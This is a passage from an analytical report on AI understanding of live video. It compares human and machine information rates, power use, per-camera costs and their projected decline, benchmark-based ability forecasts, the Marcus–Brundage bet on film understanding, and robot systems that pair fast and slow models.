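Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compare how much information the senses take in with how much people use. They estimate that each of the 6 million cones in one eye, the cells that detect colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Together that makes 1.6 billion. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million, since it has a million fibres that send up to 50 pulses per second at about two bits each. (For two eyes, this ceiling is close to LeCun's 20 million bytes per second.)

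Human behaviour conveys about ten bits of information per second. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the text is predictable. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second.

The measure covers only choices that affect the task, so it counts which key a typist presses but not how hard (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). "About ten" is a round number for rates that, in Zheng and Meister's table, run from 4.9 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, on the website of the implant company Paradromics, Matt Angle puts the limit at less than 50, which fits the table better.

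Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. His objection matters for robots, which have to calculate their balance and grip as well as choose what to do. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that the rate at which the brain processed surprises rose as the tracking task became harder, which challenges the idea of a fixed rate.

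Another objection is that people absorb far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer with experiments on kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' brains changed, but narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to about 40 amounts to only about two bits of information. The example concerns simple statistics of a scene, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of unconscious learning.

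None of these objections removes the gap. Even if behaviour used 1,000 bits per second, the senses would take in about a million times as much. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit and that nobody knows why.

Computer systems, like brains, can take in vastly more data than they put out. NVIDIA's camera system takes in about 39 million bits of uncompressed video per second and, for alerts, gives one yes-or-no answer every ten seconds. Its ratio of input to output is almost 400 million to one, compared with about 100 million to one for a person. A low output rate therefore doesn't show that the system could have discarded most of the picture at the start.

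In the eye, capacity falls only about 16-fold between the cones and the optic nerve. The brain makes the other reduction, about ten-million-fold, and goals and memory can influence what it keeps. For a video system, this supports a moderate cut, such as merging unchanged patches, before the heaviest computation, and a stricter selection once the system has received the question. It doesn't support keeping only a few bits at the camera.

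People also see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and they move their eyes when they need detail elsewhere. They can't look back at an event that has ended, so a cook looking at the recipe card may miss a pinch of salt that a recording would show.

People also keep far less information than video systems do. A person taking in ten bits per second, day and night, would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. The KV cache in NVIDIA's camera system reaches that size in about 34 seconds at 2-byte precision. The comparison assumes that Zheng and Meister are right about unconscious learning, but it suggests that a system meant to remember a whole day should store a compact account of events rather than the cache for every frame.

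### Power use

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the Jetson AGX Thor, its computer for robots, at up to 130 watts. The next table shows these ratings divided by the number of alert streams in NVIDIA's tests, with chips matched to results as in "Calculating the processing needed per second of video".

| | Power | Alert streams | Watts per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 51 | 14 |
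| Jetson AGX Thor | 130 W | 3 | 43 |
| Human brain | 20 W | – | – |

An H100 running at full load therefore uses less power per kitchen than a cook's brain, but it only answers one yes-or-no question about each ten-second chunk. The figures also leave out the power used by the rest of the server, the cooling and the camera. Running the large model at 30 frames per second takes two H100s, which draw 1,400 watts, as much as 70 brains. The same work would take only about 22 per cent of a current Rubin GPU's capacity. If other users shared the rest, this work's share of the power would be less than the two H100s draw, even if the Rubin GPU drew 6,000 watts, far more than one GPU draws today.

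It is harder to say how much more efficient the brain is per operation, because the ratio depends on which value we take from Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain. At 40 per cent of its FP8 peak, an H100 performs about 1.1 trillion FLOP per joule (one watt for one second). If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 50 trillion FLOP per joule, about 44 times as many. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain would be about 4,400 times as efficient as the H100, while at 10¹³ the H100 would be about twice as efficient as the brain.

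For a robot, total power draw matters more than this ratio. A one-kilowatt-hour battery would run a brain for 50 hours but a Thor at full power for less than eight, even if the motors used none of it.

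## Projecting cost, capacity and ability

At full load, an H100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, assuming 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but renting one costs $2.74 an hour. A buyer's cost for live video therefore depends mainly on chip and model prices, which can change within months.

### What an hour of one camera costs today

A buyer can pay a supplier for each token, or rent a chip and run an open model on it. With a supplier, the cost per hour is tokens per second, times 3,600, times the price per token. The table uses prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and Gemini's rates of 98 tokens per second at low resolution and 290 at high resolution. Both rates are for video at one frame per second with sound.

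| Model | Price per million input tokens | One hour, low resolution | One hour, high resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.11 | $0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $0.26 | $0.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.53 | $1.57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $1.41 | $4.18 |

These figures cover only the video input. Gemini 3.8 Flash's output tokens, which include its reasoning, cost five times as much as its input tokens. If the model produces 100 output tokens for each ten-second clip, an hour of video costs 14 cents more.

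A live connection can cost much more. The list has a price for video sent to Gemini 3.8 Live, which suggests that this model does accept video. Pictures cost $1 per million tokens and sound costs $3, so an hour of both would cost $1.20 if Google charged for each token once. But it charges again for everything in the context window at every turn, which probably explains the surprisingly high token count that the developer ai-and-i reported. With the default compression, a 128,000-token window holds about 77,000 tokens on average. If the cook asks a question every minute, the hour costs about $5.40, plus the spoken answers.

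The hourly cost per stream on a rented chip is the chip's hourly rental price divided by the number of streams it handles. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In NVIDIA's test, an H100 handled 51 alert streams, or about 45 with the recommended headroom. At $2.74 an hour and 45 streams, alerts cost about 6 cents per camera per hour. Captions cost about 9 cents, because the chip handles only 29 streams.

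The rented chip's 6 cents is about half of Flash-Lite's 11, and the chip reads eight times as many tokens for each second of video. At the chip's 784 tokens per second of video, Flash-Lite would cost 85 cents, 14 times as much. Google's price has to cover idle chips, staff, the development of the model and any profit. Flash-Lite may also be larger and more capable than the model NVIDIA tested, but Google doesn't publish its size.

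The rental figure excludes the staff who run the system. If they cost $50,000 a year, they would add 13 cents per hour for each of the 45 cameras, twice the hardware cost. The figure also applies only if all 45 cameras run day and night. Someone with a single camera would pay the full $2.74 per hour. On hardware cost alone, renting becomes cheaper than low-resolution Flash-Lite at 26 cameras and cheaper than Gemini 3.8 Flash at 11, or at six once Gemini 3.8 Flash's price doubles in January.

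### The 13-fold trend

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

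How fast the cost falls depends on the task and on how long models have been able to do it. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold per year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold per year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

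Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold per year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's work, found falls of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the score. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* put the fall over the year to August 2026 at about 30-fold.

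All these rates are for a fixed level of ability, and the price of a product line can rise in the meantime. Google's *Gemini Developer API Pricing* once listed video input for Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 per million tokens. The standard price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is five times that. If a kitchen service had always switched to the newest Flash model, its costs would have risen. If the older model was good enough for its needs, it could now look for a cheaper model that matches it.

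There are good reasons to doubt that video will follow the 13-fold trend. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes them in full. A newer model can reach the same score on these with fewer parameters or less reasoning. In live video, most of the computation goes into reading frames, which keep arriving however capable the model is. Agentic search doesn't avoid this computation, because it works only on recordings.

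Much of the work also happens outside the language model. NVIDIA's test of token removal suggested that reading tokens in the language model accounts for only about 40 per cent of the processing time that limits how many streams a chip can handle. If that step took no time and nothing else improved, a chip could handle only about 1.7 times as many cameras. To get a 13-fold saving, developers would also have to speed up decompression, resizing and the vision encoder.

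Prices may also have fallen partly because investors are covering suppliers' losses, as Nils Lehr argued in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. If so, some of the fall could reverse. The cost of running an open model on a rented chip includes no such subsidy for the model, and no premium that could disappear once an ability is no longer new, so it will probably fall more slowly than a supplier's prices.

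### Chips and memory

Roodman and Bye say that the price of thought, their term for the cost of a given score, falls six times faster than the price of computing. This comparison makes sense only if the rates are measured in logarithms. A 13-fold yearly fall in the price of thought then means that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year (the sixth root of 13), so the same money buys about 50 per cent more computing. Dividing 13 by 6 would give about 2.2, but the same method would give an absurd result for electricity. They say that AI's price falls 54 times faster than electricity's did, and dividing 13 by 54 would mean that electricity became four times more expensive every year.

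Rental prices don't follow this trend smoothly. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers after years of seemingly endless demand. Anyone who signed a three-year contract at October's prices may have paid too much.

A newer chip saves money only if its rental price rises by a smaller factor than its useful speed. At FP8, a Rubin GPU has 8.8 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so it is cheaper for work limited by arithmetic if it rents for less than about $24 per hour. For work limited by memory speed, it is cheaper below about $16 per hour.

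Memory prices can also rise, as they did steeply in late 2025, when data centres bought much of the supply. If memory makes up a third of a server's cost and its price doubles, the server costs a third more, which offsets about eight months of the usual progress in chips.

Memory matters most for systems that keep a long history of video. In the example from "Calculating memory and delay for a continuous stream", an H100 had enough memory for only one camera with 5.6 minutes of history. That camera costs $2.74 per hour instead of 6 cents, so a smaller KV cache would save this system far more than faster arithmetic would.

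### One to three years ahead

The projection below starts from two hourly prices: 6.1 cents for a rented H100 and 53 cents for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low resolution. The Gemini price is the standard one, because an introductory price is a poor basis for a forecast.

In the slow case, only chips get cheaper, by a factor of 1.5 per year. The middle case multiplies this by the 3-fold gain from algorithms in *The Price of Progress*, giving 4.5. That is close to Roodman and Bye's 4.7 for abilities that models have had for two years. In the fast case, video follows the full 13-fold trend.

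| Cents per camera-hour | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chip, slow | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Rented chip, middle | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Rented chip, fast | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, slow | 35 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, middle | 12 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, fast | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Watching one kitchen around the clock for a year now costs about $530 with the rented chip and about $4,600 with Gemini 3.8 Flash at the standard price. In the middle case, the yearly cost would fall after three years to about $6 with the chip and $51 with Gemini.

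The annual rate of price decline matters far more than anything else in this table. After three years, the slow and fast cases differ by a factor of 650, while the two starting prices differ by a factor of less than nine.

The cost of electricity is a check on these projections. When an H100 handles 45 cameras, each camera's share of the power is about 16 watts, which costs 0.16 cents per hour. In the fast case, the hourly cost per camera on a rented chip falls to 0.003 cents in three years. Even if electricity were the only cost, the energy used per camera would have to fall more than 50-fold. In the middle case it would have to fall by a little more than half, which is much easier to believe. The middle case is therefore a better basis for budgeting an established task such as yes-or-no alerts, and a cautious buyer would check that the plan still works in the slow case.

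### How many cameras the world's AI chips could watch

An estimate of the world's capacity needs the total number of AI chips, which nobody has counted exactly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives two figures that help. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped TPUs, the chips it makes for Google, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. The rest of the estimate goes as follows:

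1. Growth of 2.6-fold per year is 27 per cent per quarter, so the latest quarter's chips make up about 21 per cent of the total.
2. If Broadcom's TPUs were a quarter of all new capacity, the quarter added the equivalent of 8 million H100s.
3. The total is then 8 million ÷ 0.21, or about 38 million H100s.
4. At 45 alert streams each, they could watch 1.7 billion cameras at once.

The number of surveillance cameras is also uncertain. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that it would pass one billion in 2021, and the estimate here uses one billion as a round number.

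| What the model does | Streams per H100 | Streams worldwide | Share of one billion cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 8 frames per second, alerts | 45 | 1.7 billion | 170% |
| 100 billion active parameters, 1 frame per second | 15 | 580 million | 58% |
| 100 billion active parameters, 30 frames per second | 0.5 | 19 million | 2% |

The first row uses NVIDIA's measurements. The other rows use the calculation for the language model's parameters, assuming 40 per cent utilisation, so their estimates are a little too optimistic.

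The choice of model and frame rate matters most, since it changes the result 90-fold. Broadcom's share is a guess, but a share of 15 per cent instead of 50 would change the total only about 3-fold. Converting every chip to an equivalent number of H100s also causes errors, as NVIDIA's results for its small Thor computer showed.

The table assumes that every AI chip in the world is used only to monitor cameras. With 1 per cent of those chips, simple alerts could run for 17 million cameras, fewer than one in 50. Money is also a limit. At 6 cents per camera per hour, monitoring a billion cameras for a year would cost about $530 billion, roughly 13 times what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. In the middle case, the cost would fall to about $26 billion in two years. "Judging what live video understanding makes possible" considers what such monitoring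 would mean for the people being filmed.

If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold per year, it will be almost 18 times as large in three years. Even the large model at 30 frames per second could then process video from a third of the billion cameras, without better software. Epoch AI's measure of capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but it also includes memory and communication between chips, which matter a lot when models write long outputs. Processing live video mostly involves reading input, so 2.6 is the safer figure.

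### Where the savings go

Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily lead to smaller bills. CatalystNeuro's article explains this with the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it gets cheaper that their total spending on it rises. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and now spends at a rate of nearly $40 billion per year, according to Epoch AI, even though the price of a given ability fell quickly over the same period. This spending includes training, so it doesn't measure customer demand alone.

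Running low-resolution Flash-Lite on a kitchen camera at one frame per second, for two hours of cooking a day, costs about $6 per month. If the price falls, the cook could use up the savings in at least three ways. Detecting a pinch of salt takes about eight frames per second, which raises the number of tokens 5.7-fold. Leaving the camera on all night to watch for smoke means 12 times as many hours. Switching to Gemini 4 Argon for better answers costs 13 times as much per token.

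Together, the three changes increase the bill about 900-fold, to $5,800 per month at today's prices. Falling prices would bring it back to $6 in four and a half years in the middle case, and in just under three years in the fast case.

An ordinary camera records 30 frames per second for at most 24 hours a day, which limits how much video there is to process. Once a system processes every frame, spending grows through larger models and more cameras. Buyers who want to keep the savings should decide what the system has to do and, each time the contract comes up for renewal, look for the cheapest model that passes their own test.

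### Projecting ability from benchmarks

A straight-line projection of ability from benchmark scores soon gives impossible results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85 per cent on Video-MME in 2025, and Qwen3.8-Max later scored 90.4 per cent. Two more gains of the same size would take the score to about 101 per cent.

It works better to project the odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In this example, the odds rose 1.66-fold, from 5.7 to 9.4. Two more increases of the same proportion would give scores of 94 and then 96 per cent. The two models' test conditions may also have differed, so even this projection is only an illustration.

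Video-MME-v2 leaves more room for progress. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 66.1 per cent of the test's questions correctly, and human experts answered 94.9 per cent correctly. To match the experts, a model's odds of answering correctly would have to rise 9.5-fold, from 1.95 to 18.6. One result isn't enough to calculate how fast those odds are rising, so the table uses rates from other tests. The OSWorld scores, for simple tasks on a computer, come from Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025.

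| Assumed rise in the odds per year | Source of the rate | Experts' score reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Cautious assumption | Mid-2029 |
| 8-fold | OSWorld during 2025, from 24.5 to 72.6% | Spring 2027 |
| 67-fold | FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 | Autumn 2026 |

The last row implies that a model may already have matched the experts, which could be checked by running the test on a current model. Without a second result on the same test, the projected date has a range of about three years. OSWorld is perhaps the best guide of the three because its tasks involve looking at a screen, though a screen changes much less often than a kitchen scene.

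The method fails when scores approach a benchmark's maximum. If 5 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 95 per cent, and the curve will flatten there even if models keep improving. Near the top, small changes in the score also mean large changes in the odds. Going from 94 to 96 per cent raises the odds by about half, but on a 300-question benchmark it takes only six more correct answers.

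Researchers usually respond with a harder test, on which scores start lower. The best score drops when a forecaster switches from Video-MME to Video-MME-v2, for example, although no model has become worse. The forecaster can link the scores from old and new tests only if some models have been tested on both. Because of the shortcuts described in "Testing whether a model understands what it watches", a rising score may also partly reflect better guessing from the wording. Projecting how much the video improves a model's score, instead of the total score, avoids much of this problem.

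### Gary Marcus's film test

Few public forecasts are only about video. The best known comes from Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI. An early version of his test called for a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a language model could pass using just a transcript, except for films with little speech, such as *Flow*.

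In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew up five conditions, and AI would have to meet at least three of them (Marcus, 2022). The first was to watch films and explain accurately what was going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.

A stricter version is one of ten tasks in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out these terms:

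| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Date | 30 December 2024 |
| Film task | The AI watches a mainstream film that is new to it, without reading reviews. It must follow the plot twists and know when to laugh, summarise the film without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters, their conflicts and motives, and how these change |
| Result | Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027; otherwise Marcus wins |
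| Stakes | $2,000 from Marcus or $20,000 from Brundage, to a charity of the winner's choice |
| Systems | Some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems |
| Cost | Modest, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task |
| Judges | A panel that both accept, with broad discretion and months to decide if they need them |

The bet is still open, with almost 13 months to go. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance on the Metaculus prediction site's question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That figure is nearly two years old, and it is weak evidence of how well AI will understand films, because the other tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI passes all six of the easier tasks, Brundage still needs it to pass two of the four hardest, so he could lose even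 if AI understands films well.

Cost won't be the obstacle in the film task, because a two-hour film at low resolution comes to about 706,000 tokens, which Gemini 4 Argon can read for less than $3. The strongest current models can probably answer questions about the plot, given their results on difficult video questions. Knowing when to laugh may be harder. If the judges want the system to laugh during the film, it also has to respond at the right moment, and the best live model in the DIVE test did that only 54 per cent of the time. If a written list of the funny scenes is enough, the model can process the whole film before answering. The judges could make the task a fairer test of watching by choosing a new film with long scenes without speech.

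### The record of recent forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

Todd reports that some of his own forecasts were too low. He had forecast a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but models reached 94 per cent by September 2026. On a programming test, he had expected 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. He gives two main reasons. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he treated a rise from 10 to 12 per cent as equal to a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, although the second represents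 far more progress.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. According to Todd, Marcus had dismissed a 2025 prediction of such progress as "pure fantasy", which is relevant to his doubts about films.

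Not every forecast was too low. In Epoch AI's review, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62 per cent and models scored 82. Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high, but he correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

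None of these forecasts was about video, so they can't show that people underestimate progress in video too. But they are a reason to take the earlier dates in the Video-MME-v2 table seriously, and to plan a kitchen system so that its owner can change the model without replacing the cameras.

Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months. OpenAI said in July 2026 that video for GPT-Live would follow "soon". If "soon" meant six months, video would arrive between January 2027 and January 2028, based on Todd's range.

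## Judging what live video understanding makes possible

Robots, assistants and security cameras need different frame rates, delays and error rates. Whether GPT-Live gets video in January 2027 or a year later matters to a cook who wants advice from it, but much less to one who wants a robot to stir the sauce. The table gives rough estimates for each use, based largely on the event lengths and timings in earlier sections.

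| Use | Pictures per second | Acceptable delay | Tolerable errors | Where the model can run | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm near people | 20 or more | Under 0.1 s | Almost none that could hurt someone | Fast part on the robot | Reliable hands |
| Writing a procedure from a recording | 1 to 5 | Hours | A few, if an expert checks the draft | Anywhere | Reasons that the video doesn't show |
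| Following work on a screen | One per click | 1 to 2 s | A few, if the user can undo each step | On the computer or remotely | Long tasks without a mistake |
| Glasses that answer and warn | 1 for answers, 5 for warnings | 1 s for answers, 0.5 s for warnings | A few needless warnings a day | Mostly remotely | Battery life and timing |
| Security alerts | 1 to 8 | About 10 s | About one false alarm per million checks | On site or remotely | A low enough false-alarm rate |

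### Why robots need a fast model beside a slow one

A moving cup changes position while a robot's model is working out where it is. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this lag by adding fixed delays to robot models in a simulator. With objects moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which an object moves only one centimetre, cut success from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent on one task and from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent on another.

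Starting calculations more often lets the robot act on newer pictures, as in the example of the child's hand over the pan in the first section. If each movement takes 50 milliseconds and each calculation takes 100, Wen and colleagues' formula gives an average picture age of 200 milliseconds when the robot stops to calculate after every five movements, and 125 milliseconds when it calculates continuously. But calculating continuously requires ten calculations per second instead of about three.

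A large model can't run 200 times per second on a robot's own computer. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes Helix, a system in which a model with 7 billion parameters runs seven to nine times per second and one with 80 million runs 200 times per second. At two bytes per parameter, the large model takes up 14 gigabytes. The AGX Orin fetches 204.8 gigabytes per second from memory, so it could read the large model at most about 15 times per second. Reading it 200 times per second would need almost 14 times the Orin's memory speed. Reading the small model at that rate needs only 32 gigabytes per second.

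*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how two such models can work together. The large one processes the picture and the instruction and passes on its internal results whenever it finishes. The small one has its own vision encoder and combines the newest picture with the latest results from the large model to predict the next movements. The large model's results are always slightly out of date, so the researchers trained the small model on pairs of inputs with random time gaps between them. In a kitchen, the large model would identify which pan holds the sauce, and the small one would keep the spoon in the pan if the pan slid.

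DASH maintained 20 updates per second with large models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When the robot had to wait for the large model each time, the rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 updates per second as the model grew. In simulation, DASH raised the success rate by only 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. On a real humanoid, it succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts to pick something up and put it down, against 16 of 24 for the version that waited. Chance would seldom produce such a gap, but with only 24 attempts, DASH's true success rate could still be 80 per cent.

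Pairing a slow model with a fast one can cause errors of its own. *UniFS* (2026) gives typical rates of one to five updates per second for the slow model and 20 to 50 for the fast one, and warns that a wide gap leaves the fast model working from outdated context. If the cook swaps two pans, the arm may keep reaching for the wrong one until the slow model's next update. A smaller model also isn't always faster. On two computers suitable for robots, *VLA-HWBench* (2026) found that the number of parameters explained at most 15 per cent of the variation in delay. The number of rounds of calculation a model needs to produce its movements mattered more.

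The fast model has to run on the robot, because a lost connection would otherwise leave the arm without control mid-movement, but the slow model can run elsewhere. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot and controls its movement, and offered its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, over the internet.

The reasoning model is still imprecise about time. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model finds the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a jug pours 40 millilitres per second, an error of that size would put about 38 millilitres too much or too little into the cup.

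### What robots have done so far

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. Google reported a success rate of 96 per cent. The system divided the work in the same way as DASH, with Gemini Robotics ER tracking the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

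Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the robot had to pick 1,000 brackets in an eight-hour shift, a 4 per cent failure rate would mean 40 failures, or one every 12 minutes. A factory could employ one person to correct several robots' mistakes. A household would probably find that rate unacceptable, especially if the robot handled hot pans.

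Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on a wider range of work. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten tasks. For each task, it practised in five scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then scored in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

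GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and every model succeeded at walking to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes, leaving 21 in 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry made it into the washing machine.

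Tests on real robots show similar limits and very fast progress. In Ember-0, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2 per cent. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot control, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). But on one set of especially hard tasks with real robots, the best model finished one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 for each task completed. Playground calculates that the best model would finish about nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but only about one in four at the pace of the past two years. The faster pace is based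 on just three months, so the higher figure is a poor basis for a buyer's plans.

### Whether live perception is the main thing missing

One interpretation of these results is that AI already knows enough about the physical world and mainly lacks a continuous, timely view of it. Wen and colleagues' experiments support this for moving objects. Cameras have also proved more useful than some specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of robot challenges says he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require sensing force. The company Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations.

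The other view is that reasoning, dexterity or reliability holds robots back more than a lack of live video understanding. GPT-6 Astra's success with robots is good evidence for this, because the model doesn't accept video. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the results were impressive after five attempts. The canvas stays still while the model thinks, so the task needs hardly any live perception. The doubling on Ember-0 also came from a better model on the same tasks.

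Dexterity varies widely even when the robot can see equally well. In Google DeepMind's tests of the earlier Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Both tasks involve the same bulb and hand, but screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread, where a slight error in position or force is enough to fail.

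Sometimes a model recognises an object but fails because it lacks the knowledge to handle it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The four general models in the test beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one specialised model on complex movements such as opening doors and pouring.

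Wen and colleagues' figures roughly separate failures caused by delay from other failures in one case. Their robot models succeeded almost every time when nothing moved. On the harder task with a moving object, delay lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points, which faster perception could recover. But 28.5 per cent of attempts failed even without a delay, and preventing those failures would require better prediction or movement.

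The second view therefore fits most current household tasks better. The models still fail at dishes and laundry, even though a robot can do them slowly. Live perception becomes the limit when objects or people move, so it is essential for safety in a kitchen with children. Reliability matters in both cases. A dinner that takes 20 steps, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, would succeed only 44 per cent of the time.

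### Learning a job from a recording or a screen

A restaurant might want to record its best cook and have a model write down the procedure. This is one of the easier uses to support, because the model can take hours, run anywhere and go back over difficult passages. At three or four frames per second, it would catch most of the steps. Agentic search can find them in a long recording with far fewer tokens than processing the whole video, and a mistake does little harm if the cook reads the draft before anyone uses it.

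Models are weakest on small details. In the furniture-shop video described in "Testing whether a model understands what it watches", the three strongest systems counted one price tag instead of four, so a model recording a recipe could easily get the number of spoonfuls wrong. If a model records each step of a 20-step procedure correctly 97 per cent of the time, only 54 per cent of the procedures it records will contain no mistakes.

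The video also can't show why the cook did something. The cook may have turned down the heat because of a smell, or because the recipe always says so. A model given only one recording can't distinguish these reasons, and its procedure will fail when the next sauce behaves differently. Asking the cook to talk while working would help, as would recording the job on several days, including one when something went wrong.

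A robot needs more than a written procedure to learn a task. According to the Scientific American interview, a person usually guides the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times. Recordings of these sessions include the robot's own movements, which a film of a human cook doesn't.

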